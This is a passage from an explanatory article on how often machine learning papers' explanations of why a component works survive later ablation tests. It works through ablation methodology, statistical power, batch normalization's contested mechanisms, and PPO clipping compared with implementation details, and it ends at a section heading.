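# How often machine learning papers' claims about why a component works survive later ablation

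## What a claim about mechanism says, and how ablation tests it

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove, scramble or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. Researchers who introduce a new part usually report that it raises a score and give a reason. That reason can be wrong even when the reported score is correct, and researchers usually test it with an ablation.

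Most of the systems concerned are neural networks, which perform calculations in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The transformation depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and even a small language model has several hundred million of them. A training program sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the network examples, computing a single number for how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because nobody picks the final values by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given part of the finished network will do. "Component" here means any separable part of a model or of its training, such as a layer, a larger module, a special kind of input token, an extra term in the loss, or a reward signal.

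### Performance claims and mechanism claims

Suppose a group builds a language model that answers questions about long documents. The group adds a module that it calls a memory, and accuracy rises from 70 to 74 per cent. The performance claim is that the model scores better with the module than without it. The mechanism claim is that it scores better because the module stores facts from early pages and supplies them for questions that depend on them. The accuracy figures are decent evidence for the performance claim but very weak evidence for the mechanism claim, because the new model also has more parameters, uses more computation per question, and probably went through more rounds of tuning than the old one.

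*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argued that papers often present speculation as explanation, and that later papers then repeat it as fact. One of its examples was "internal covariate shift", which the original batch normalization paper gave as the reason for the method's success. Another was Steinhardt's own earlier claim that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, which he had made without running any experiment on the effect of dimension. As a better model, it pointed to the paper on dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The dropout paper speculated at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but kept all of the speculation in a section labelled "Motivation".

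Lipton and Steinhardt also complained that authors propose several changes at once, skip the ablations, and credit the gains to the most novel change. Their main example was work by Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of published improvements credited to new network designs and traced them to better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts. When the designs were tuned comparably, the LSTM, which has hardly been modified since 1997, performed best.

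Lipton and Steinhardt argued from examples, mostly taken from the work of established researchers. They said they were not giving a balanced view of the field, and they did not count cases, so their essay cannot supply a failure rate. They also acknowledged that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it for the 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition, because the result was so large and the experiments took so much computation. That paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. They wrote that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Researchers can also learn how a method works from error analysis or from checks under changed conditions, and an ablation that locates the source of a gain may not explain why the gain occurs.

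### Four verdicts

A mechanism claim survives if the component helps and the gain disappears when researchers disable the stated function. It survives in part if the stated function accounts for some of the gain, or for all of it but only on some tasks or in some models. The verdict is "wrong explanation" if the component helps, but not through the stated function, and "unneeded component" if researchers can remove the component, or scramble it where removal is impossible, with little or no loss.

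A wrong explanation is easy to confuse with an unneeded component because either one refutes the published account, but they lead to different decisions. Suppose a paper says a module raised a model's score to 74 per cent by carrying information from one page to the next. If the model also reaches 74 per cent with a module of the same size that cannot carry information between pages, the explanation is wrong, but engineers should keep the module or something like it. If the model reaches 74 per cent with no module, they can delete the module and look for the source of the gain elsewhere, perhaps in the tuning.

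Showing that the explanation for a component is wrong also takes different evidence from showing that the component is unneeded. The first requires two results, that removing the component hurts performance and that disabling only its stated function does not. The second requires only that removing the component makes no difference, but the absence of a difference is hard to establish. The finding also applies only to the stage tested. An extra loss term, for example, does nothing in a finished model but may have shaped its parameters during training.

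### Tests on a finished model

The tests run roughly from weaker to stronger. Test-time removal, which takes the least compute, switches the component off in a trained model and reruns the benchmark without further training. If the score holds, the model can do that benchmark without the component. A collapse in the score shows less about the component than it might seem to, because training fitted all the parts to one another and almost any large cut does damage.

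A collapse in accuracy after a component is removed does not necessarily show that the type of component matters. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that combines information across a text using 18 layers of "linear attention" and 6 of ordinary attention. Removing all 6 ordinary attention layers cut mean accuracy on five benchmarks to 0.210, while removing 6 random layers cut it to 0.206. Removing all 18 linear attention layers cut it to 0.202, while removing 18 random layers cut it to 0.199. On this measure, the damage came from the number of layers removed, whatever their type.

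Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, gave a different result. It rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers, and to an average of 41,154 without 6 random layers. But most of that average came from one random draw that included the first layer. The other four draws averaged about 350, less than the 625 from the targeted removal. Three to five random draws are too few to support a firm conclusion.

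Switching off a component also requires choosing a replacement for its output, because later layers still need a value from it. Li and Janson describe the options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let A(x) be the component's output on an input x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the output on another input x′ drawn at random. None of these replacements carries information about x, and each can hurt the model's performance in two ways. Through deletion, the model loses the component's information about x. Through what Li and Janson call spoofing, the replacement distorts what later layers compute, either because it belongs to a different input or because it is inconsistent with the other values they receive. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needs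 the component. For example, a component that outputs the same constant on every input carries no information about x, yet setting it to zero could severely damage the model's performance.

Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on a random input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with the component held at a, L is the loss that measures the difference between the two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can give a smaller average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses for different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

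Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. So most of the importance measured by zero ablation was spoofing. Even optimal ablation measures only how heavily a model relies on a component's information. It takes another kind of test to find out what that information is and whether it matches a paper's explanation.

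Scrambling comes closer to testing the mechanism claim. In the running example, for each document, a researcher would give the model the memory contents it had built from a different document. The module keeps its size, computation and usual range of values, and loses only the link between content and document. *Shannon observables* (2025) gives a single definition that covers removal, mean replacement and this kind of shuffling, which requires the substitute to be statistically independent of the inputs and of the answer. By that standard, all three destroy the same information but differ in how much else they disturb.

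If scrambling does not reduce performance, the content specific to each document was not producing the gain. If removing the component does reduce performance, the component helps in some other way, such as through the extra computation, and the explanation is wrong. The test is limited because shuffled content may still be useful. For example, if every document is a rental contract, the memory of one contract is a fair guide to the next.

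A stricter test reverses the component's stated function, for example by making the memory return the least relevant entry instead of the most relevant. If the claim about mechanism is right, the score should fall below what the model gets with no memory. If the score doesn't change, that is strong evidence against the claim.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put removal and reversal on a single scale. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and recorded a neuron's value on each, a(x) and a(x′). With m as the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), they set the neuron to

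a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it takes the value that belongs to the opposite statement. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, reversing a single neuron in this way cut the model's combined margin for right over wrong answers from 7.78 to 3.67. Zero and mean ablation also correspond to values of λ, but those values vary from prompt to prompt and the experimenter does not choose them. Two studies that both "removed" a component may therefore have changed it by quite different amounts. A strong effect from reversal proves that later layers use the signal, but the model might still work without it.

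### Training again without the component

All the tests so far leave the other parameters unchanged. In a retrained ablation, researchers delete the component and train the altered model from scratch, so that the remaining parts can adapt. This avoids the disruption of removing a component from a trained model, and it directly informs the decision most readers of a paper face, which is whether to include the component at all. But it takes much more compute, and it tests a different model from the original. If the retrained model does as well, the method does not need the component. The component may still have worked exactly as claimed in the original model, with other parts taking over its job in the retrained one.

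Deleting a component usually makes the model smaller as well, so a drop in performance after retraining could reflect lost capacity. Researchers can address this with a matched control, a comparison model with the same size, data and training that lacks only the function in question. For the memory module, the control would use an equally large module that sees one page at a time. If the control falls back to 70 per cent, the mechanism claim has passed a hard test. If it reaches 74, the explanation was wrong. Such controls are imperfect because researchers can rarely remove one function and leave everything else untouched.

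*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran several of these tests on one classifier, which sorts ultrasound images into ten classes. Each part of the full design had a sensible rationale. A router sends each image to specialised sub-networks ("experts"), and a gate gives more weight to a shared fallback branch when the router is uncertain.

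They first took three trained models and forced the gate fully to the experts, then fully to the fallback. The predicted class differed between these two settings on only 1.0 per cent of images. Next they removed the gate, the fallback and two related parts, and retrained with ten different random starting points. The score (macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, with a maximum of 1) went from 0.790 to 0.785. Because they removed all four parts at once, this result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Finally they replaced the whole design, including the router and experts, with one plain block, which gave a model of 2.41 million parameters, against 2.44 million for the full design. Trained with the same objective, this simpler model scored 0.778 on the main image collection, where the full design scored 0.790, and 0.927 on a second collection, where the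 full design scored 0.912. Since the full design did better on one collection and worse on the other, these results give little reason to think the extra parts help.

### When two parts can do the same job

Removing one part at a time can miss a part's contribution when another part can do the same job, whatever replacement value is used. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either one is enough to answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time. With both removed, the model does no better than chance.

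| Parts left in place | Accuracy | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | none |
| B only | 90% | 0 points |
| A only | 90% | 0 points |
| neither | 50% | 40 points |

A researcher who tests A alone and B alone will find that each seems unneeded, but deleting both destroys the model's ability.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this to the problem of overdetermination in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if either one had held back, so by the test "would it have happened without this?" neither throw was a cause. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would break the bottle only if hers didn't. Language models contain parts that act as backups, like Billy's rock in this case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong,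 Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing three parts of GPT-2 small along with their backups did 1.9 times the damage of the individual removals added together. This backup behavior is called self-repair, and it causes ablation to underestimate how much a part matters.

Removing parts in combination would solve this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ possible subsets. Starting with the parts broken and repairing them one at a time takes fewer experiments. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two small circuits. In an OR circuit, like the table above, breaking either part alone does nothing, but if both start out broken, repairing either one restores the answer. In an AND circuit, breaking either part ruins the answer, and if both are broken, repairing only one does not restore it. Removal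 therefore finds necessary parts and restoration finds sufficient ones, so an ablation study that only removes parts one at a time will miss the OR case.

Information can also be duplicated within one layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe, a simple classifier trained to read y from the layer, happens to use the first copy, and erasing that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the model also reads the first copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still in the layer. If it reads the second copy instead, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model depends on y completely. So neither a large drop in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the information.

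Jiang found the pattern in real networks. In one that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, erasing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe could still decode the depth perfectly. Jiang then erased directions until no simple probe could decode the target, and two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent. Training a new probe after the erasure takes little compute and checks whether the erasure worked, but only for information that a linear probe can decode.

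### When no difference appears

A component is judged unneeded when the scores with and without it are about equal, but small experiments can easily produce that result even when the component helps. Training starts from random numbers, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different score on each run. If scores vary by two points from run to run, comparing two runs with the component to two without it will usually miss a real loss of one point. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes this error as common across the sciences: researchers find no statistically significant difference and report that there is none, when the data may have been too few or too noisy to show one.

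The remedy is to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, a figure called the non-inferiority margin. Drug regulators have used such margins for decades in trials that compare a new drug with an established one, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) is the American guidance. The new drug passes if the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, rules out a shortfall as large as the margin. In an ablation, the stripped model corresponds to the new drug and the full model to the established one.

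Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the stripped model scores 0.3 points lower on average. If the interval runs from 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher, the stripped model is non-inferior, and it is fair to call the component unneeded. If the interval runs from 1.9 points lower to 1.3 points higher, the result is inconclusive, even though the average difference is the same. An equivalence test is the two-sided version, which requires the whole interval to lie within the margin in both directions.

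Song and colleagues applied such a rule with a margin of 0.01. Deleting the gate and its related parts lowered the classification score by 0.0055 on average, but the interval ran from a drop of 0.0145 to a gain of 0.0036. They called this result inconclusive, along with every other comparison of classification scores in the study. Ten runs per model were too few to show either that the extra parts helped or that they could be removed.

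Most ablations use fewer. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many runs such a verdict needs. For two methods, the variance of the measured difference is

Var(Δ̂) = (σ₁² + v₁)/n₁ + (σ₂² + v₂)/n₂

where n is the number of training runs of each method, σ² the variation between runs, and v the noise from having a limited number of test items. A bigger test set shrinks v and leaves σ² alone, so past a certain point only more training runs help. The formula assumes fresh test items for every run, but with a shared test set the number of runs sets the limit in the same way. Their own case was a comparison of two training methods with two runs each and a margin of 0.01. With run-to-run variation as large as they observed, that design had about a 3 per cent chance of certifying equivalence. An 80 per cent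 chance would have taken about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. For large language models, twelve training runs is usually out of the question, which is one reason why so much of the evidence comes from small models or from test-time ablation.

The FDA guidance sets the largest defensible margin at the established drug's whole known benefit, and calls for a smaller one in most cases. By the same logic, if a component was supposed to add four points, a margin of four would let the model without it pass after losing nearly all of the gain. The guidance also requires assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could have detected a difference had there been one. Two drugs can look alike because both work or because neither does. An ablation runs a similar risk when the benchmark doesn't test what the component does. A memory for earlier pages will look unneeded on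 one-page documents whether or not it works, so a careful test first reproduces the original gain before removing the component.

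## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Batch normalization is a neural network layer that speeds up training. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and attributed the speedup to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", an explanation that Lipton and Steinhardt later criticised as speculation. The layer was widely used within a few years. Researchers have since tested both the original explanation and its best-known successor.

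### What the layer computes

Networks usually train on small random groups of examples, or mini-batches. For each example, every unit in a layer produces a number, its activation. Batch normalization takes the m activations x₁, …, x_m of one unit across a mini-batch and computes

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ  and  σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The values x̂ᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the earlier layers output. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters. With γ = σ and β = μ, the layer returns the original values, so adding it does not restrict what the network can represent. In the finished network, fixed averages from training replace μ and σ, so that the output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

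Each training step changes all the layers at once, so the distribution of a layer's inputs keeps shifting while that layer is adapting to it. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and expected it to cause two problems. Later layers would have to readjust constantly, and the drifting inputs could push sigmoid units into the flat ends of their S-shaped curve, where learning almost stops. They reasoned that holding the mean and variance of each layer's inputs fixed should reduce both problems.

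The evidence for the performance claim was strong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Google's Inception network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy. With batch normalization and no other change, it needed 13.3 million. The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, came from a version that needed 2.1 million. That version also had a learning rate (which scales each parameter update) five times higher, no dropout and several other changes. Batch normalization helped make the higher learning rate possible, because the original network's parameters grew without limit at that rate.

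The researchers had much less evidence for their claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one "typical" unit over the course of training. The inputs were steadier with batch normalization than without it, and the normalized network was more accurate. This showed only a correlation in one small network, because they did not try switching off the stabilising effect while keeping the rest of the layer. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) still built on the explanation, proposing a new method for removing the same shift. In a 2017 conference talk that compared machine learning to alchemy, Ali Rahimi criticised the explanation as a central example, according to ShortScience, a site that summarises papers.

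### Putting the instability back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps training by making the inputs to each layer more stable. They trained a VGG network, a plain stack of image-filtering layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network trained faster with batch normalization and reached 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent without it. But the inputs to a layer, plotted over training, looked about equally stable in both versions.

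They then trained a third version with random noise after every batch normalization layer. At each training step, the program drew a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25 for every unit. It multiplied each of the unit's normalized values by a number close to that scale and added a number close to that shift. Because the draws changed at every step, the layers' inputs were less stable than in the network without normalization.

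The batch-normalized network with added noise trained almost as well as the one without noise, and much better than the plain network. The plain network could not train at all with the same noise, so the noise was strong enough to matter. Batch normalization still helped when its stated function was disabled, so the original explanation of why it works was wrong. This is stronger evidence than a test-time ablation would give, because the noise was present throughout training.

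Santurkar and colleagues did not repeat the noise test on a network with sigmoid units, where large drifts could plausibly harm training most. Ioffe and Szegedy had trained such a network, a version of Inception that reached 69.8 per cent accuracy with batch normalization and never beat chance without it.

A defender of the original explanation might also say that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) pointed out that the 2015 paper had defined the shift only vaguely, which makes the claim hard to falsify. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a second definition, based on the gradient. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. For layer i with parameters Wᵢ, they compared

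Gᵢ = ∇_{Wᵢ} L(W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ, …, W_k)

G′ᵢ = ∇_{Wᵢ} L(W₁′, …, Wᵢ₋₁′, Wᵢ, …, W_k)

where the primes mark parameters that have already taken their next update. Both gradients use the same examples. The shift is the length of the difference, ‖Gᵢ − G′ᵢ‖. If it is zero, the updates to earlier layers made no difference to the direction in which layer i should move.

By this measure, batch normalization left the shift about the same or made it larger. The clearest case was a 25-layer "deep linear" network, which has no nonlinear units. The network showed almost no shift without batch normalization. Adding it made Gᵢ and G′ᵢ nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

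The third test replaced batch normalization with layers that subtract the mean but divide by something other than the standard deviation, such as a measure based on absolute values. These layers do not hold the variance fixed, and the distributions shifted more than in networks without normalization. Training still went about as well as with batch normalization, and in the deep linear network one of the substitutes did better.

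### The smoothness explanation

In place of the old account, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose positions are parameter settings. A training step relies on the slope at its starting point, and on a rough surface that slope soon becomes a bad guide. A surface is smoother if the gradient changes less per unit of distance, that is, if a smaller constant K satisfies

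‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖

for any two positions a and b. On a smoother surface, training can take larger steps safely.

To check this, they paused training at various points, moved different distances along the gradient, and measured how much the gradient changed. Early in training, it changed up to about a hundred times less in the VGG network with batch normalization than in the one without it. The substitute layers had a similar effect.

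They also proved a bound on steepness. Take one unit's outputs y across a mini-batch and insert a batch normalization layer after them, leaving everything else the same. Then

‖∇L_BN‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, ŷ⟩² )

where the gradients are with respect to y, and ŷ is the normalized version of y. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all m values up or down together. The second is the part that would stretch or shrink them. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so those parts drop out. The factor in front matters too: if training makes γ much larger than σ, the bound allows a steeper surface than before. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly restated the effect as one that holds "in certain situations", for instance when γ is smaller than σ.

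Santurkar and colleagues also stated a lemma that batch normalization brings the starting parameters closer to a good solution. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refuted it with a single unit and three data points. They started the unit at weights (1, 3), which are optimal without normalization. If the lemma were true, (1, 3) would also be a local optimum with normalization, but the gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11) instead of zero. The title claims more than this counterexample proves, because the lemma's failure in general leaves open whether batch normalization helps at the start of training in networks that people actually use.

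Some independent experiments supported the smoothness explanation. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) tried to train networks so that a flat slice through the loss surface would reproduce a random black-and-white pattern, and found this much harder with batch normalization. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) repeated the gradient measurements on other networks and again found steadier gradients.

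### Evidence against it

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, measured curvature directly in ResNets, which have "skip connections" that add each block's input to its output. Santurkar and colleagues had deliberately left ResNets out because skip connections seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization. Removing batch normalization from a 20-layer ResNet made the surface flatter, with a largest curvature of about 100 at the end of training, compared with 150 with it. Accuracy still fell from 92.0 to 87.3 per cent, so batch normalization helped this network without making the surface smoother. In deeper ResNets, removing it increased curvature, as predicted. At 32 layers, one measure of total curvature was about 10,000 without batch normalization and 2,000 with it, and removing it lowered accuracy from 92.1 to 66.6 per cent. Yao and colleagues also noted that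 the 2018 proofs cover one layer at a time and do not extend to a whole network.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) raised a more basic objection. When a network trains on all its data at once with step size η, the largest curvature of the loss surface tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. This happened with and without batch normalization, so the layer did not make the surface smoother along the path that training took. The 2018 results already showed the same pattern. Santurkar and colleagues had used a step size of 0.1, and their measure of roughness settled near 20, or 2/0.1, for the VGG network both with and without batch normalization. In the deep linear network, they had found a large difference when looking up to 30 steps ahead, but it vanished at the distance of one actual step. The normalized networks still trained faster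 at every step size.

Looking far ahead along the loss surface may explain why batch normalization permits larger steps. But the larger steps may also explain the smoothing, if batch normalization makes them possible and they then lead to smoother regions. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found the smoothing only when a batch-normalized network trained at a high learning rate. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) suggested the weaker claim that batch normalization smooths the path of training, not the loss surface itself.

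### Shrinking the residual branch

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, offered an explanation specific to ResNets. Each block computes

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f(x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ comes through the skip connection and f is the "residual branch", the part with trainable layers. Before training starts, a branch without normalization produces outputs with the same variance as its inputs. The variance therefore doubles at every block and grows as 2^ℓ. A normalized branch always adds a variance of about 1, so the total grows only as ℓ. The branch then supplies a share of about 1/(ℓ+1) of the block's output variance, or 1 per cent at block 99. Most blocks in a deep network begin by passing on their inputs nearly unchanged, which keeps the gradients well behaved.

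If this explanation is right, shrinking the branches by other means should make batch normalization unnecessary for training deep ResNets. De and Smith tested this by removing the normalization layers and multiplying each branch by a trainable number α. They compared this with two controls. One started α at 1, and the other divided each block's output by √2, which keeps the variance from exploding but leaves the branch as strong as the skip connection. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

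| Layers | Batch normalization | None, α starts at 0 | None, α starts at 1 | None, output divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 94.2% | failed | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 94.3% | failed | failed |

They also ran the opposite test. Versions of batch normalization that did not shrink the residual branch relative to the skip connection failed to train at large depths. Shrinking the branch without batch normalization had already recovered nearly all of the gain, so the two results together are much better evidence for a mechanism than either the 2015 or the 2018 paper had.

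De and Smith also questioned whether larger steps were the main benefit. With small mini-batches, the normalized network was more accurate even though the best learning rate was about the same with and without batch normalization. That rate was also well below the highest at which either network could be trained. Larger steps helped only with large mini-batches. On ImageNet, their substitute for batch normalization nearly matched it with mini-batches of 256 (74.9 per cent against 75.0) but fell behind with mini-batches of 4,096 (70.8 against 74.9).

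De and Smith's account cannot be the whole explanation, since the VGG network in the noise test has no residual branches and still gained from batch normalization. They themselves listed three benefits, in order: the ability to train deep ResNets, larger stable learning rates, and a regularising effect (less overfitting to the training data). We think it likely that no single mechanism accounts for the gain in every network.

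### Networks without normalization layers

Researchers have recently moved from explaining normalization layers to replacing them. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers usually use layer normalization, which averages over the units for one example instead of over the examples in a mini-batch, so the results are only indirect evidence about batch normalization.

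In 2025, Zhu and colleagues introduced Dynamic Tanh, an S-shaped function, as a direct replacement for normalization layers. It acts on each number separately, computes no means or variances, and performed as well as the layers it replaced. Later that year, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* found similar functions that outperformed normalization layers. Standardising the activations is therefore not necessary for good performance in the transformers tested. These results do not identify what normalization layers do, since an S-shaped function could help for different reasons.

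*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the normalization layers inside a transformer from the final one, which it treats as an anchor for the scale of the outputs. An experiment that removes them all at once would not separate their effects. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) proposes a normalization-free design for transformers and for convolutional networks, the type in which batch normalization became popular.

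None of this overturns the 2015 performance claim, which came from comparing the same networks with and without batch normalization. Batch normalization remains standard in convolutional networks, according to *Batch normalization*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award. SlidesLive, a site that hosts conference recordings, lists Ioffe's award talk under the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". The talk discussed later research for and against the proposed explanations, according to a viewer's notes in *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025).

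Ten years of successful use could not have shown that the internal covariate shift explanation was wrong, because batch normalization speeds up training whichever explanation is true. Refuting that explanation did not support the second one, which needed its own tests and held up only in part. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reported that researchers still had no consensus on the mechanism.

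Some textbooks have been slow to reflect these findings. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation". But *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target" without batch normalization, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) presents the method as a way to resolve internal covariate shift.

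## Clipping and reward signals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers have directly tested two claims about why a component works in this field. The first concerns clipping, one term in the objective of a popular algorithm called PPO. The second is the usual assumption that when a language model improves at mathematics after earning rewards for correct answers, it improves because the rewards showed which answers were correct.

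### Policy gradients and trust regions

A policy gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). In the systems discussed here, a neural network with parameters θ computes these probabilities. Policy-gradient training runs the current policy for a while, records what happened, and estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that state. In most versions a second network, trained with a loss term of its own, supplies that average. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by increasing

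L(θ) = E[ ρA ],  where ρ = π_θ(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here π is the policy that collected the data, π_θ is the updated version, and E is the average over the recorded actions. The ratio ρ starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the update has made an action.

This estimate is reliable only while π_θ stays close to π, because a policy that behaves very differently will reach states that the data hardly cover. A trust region is a limit on how far one update may move the policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, increases L(θ) under the constraint

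D_KL( π_θ(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ) ≤ δ

where D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and δ is a small constant. Enforcing the constraint takes a lot of computation. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which drops the constraint and changes the objective to

L_clip(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

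The clip function returns ρ if ρ lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took a good action with probability 0.10. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. For a bad action with the same starting probability, lowering it stops improving the objective at 0.08.

### Crossing the algorithm with its details

PPO scored higher than TRPO on standard benchmarks, and researchers widely credited PPO's clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested that explanation. The experiments used small simulated robots and are old by the field's standards, but their design is still a good model for testing such claims.

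OpenAI's standard PPO code contained nine changes that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all. They included rescaling rewards, normalizing observations, lowering the learning rate over time and using a special method to set the starting parameters. None of these depends on clipping, and most would work equally well in TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine changes in all 16 on/off combinations on two tasks, with five agents per combination. Three of the four (reward scaling, the starting parameters and the falling learning rate) had large effects.

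They then tested each of the two update rules with and without the details. For TRPO, they replaced the falling learning rate with a gradually changing limit on the KL divergence. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table gives the average reward, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The last row shows a further test of PPO with ε set so high that clipping never happens.

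| Update rule | Details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 (3157–3426) | 2513 (2391–2632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO | no | 2735 (2602–2866) | 2142 (2008–2279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | yes | 3050 (2976–3126) | 2466 (2381–2549) | 1030 (979–1083) |
| TRPO | no | 2791 (2709–2873) | 2043 (1948–2136) | 586 (576–596) |
| PPO, no clipping | yes | 2867 (2701–3024) | 2371 (2316–2424) | 831 (798–869) |

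Engstrom and colleagues summarized the first four rows with two measures. The effect of the algorithm is the larger of two differences: PPO against TRPO with the details, and PPO against TRPO without them. On Walker2d these are 242 and 56, so the measure is 242. The effect of the details is the larger of the gains that they bring to PPO and to TRPO, which on Walker2d are 557 and 259. Across Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid, changing the algorithm was worth at most 242, 99 and 224, and changing the details was worth at most 557, 421 and 444. (The averages in the table give 423 for Hopper, slightly more than the published 421.)

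In the same table, PPO as released outscored plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Adding the implementation details to TRPO, without changing its update rule, closed 259 points of the gap on Walker2d and 423 on Hopper, and put TRPO 224 points ahead on Humanoid. Changing only the update rule from TRPO's to PPO's, with the details in neither program, moved the reward by −56, +99 and +88 respectively. The details were therefore a hidden cause of most of the gain, as in the cases Lipton and Steinhardt had complained about.

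The update rule still mattered. With the details included, the intervals for PPO and TRPO do not overlap on Walker2d, where PPO did better, or on Humanoid, where TRPO did better. The comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best combination of details but took PPO's from the OpenAI code.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

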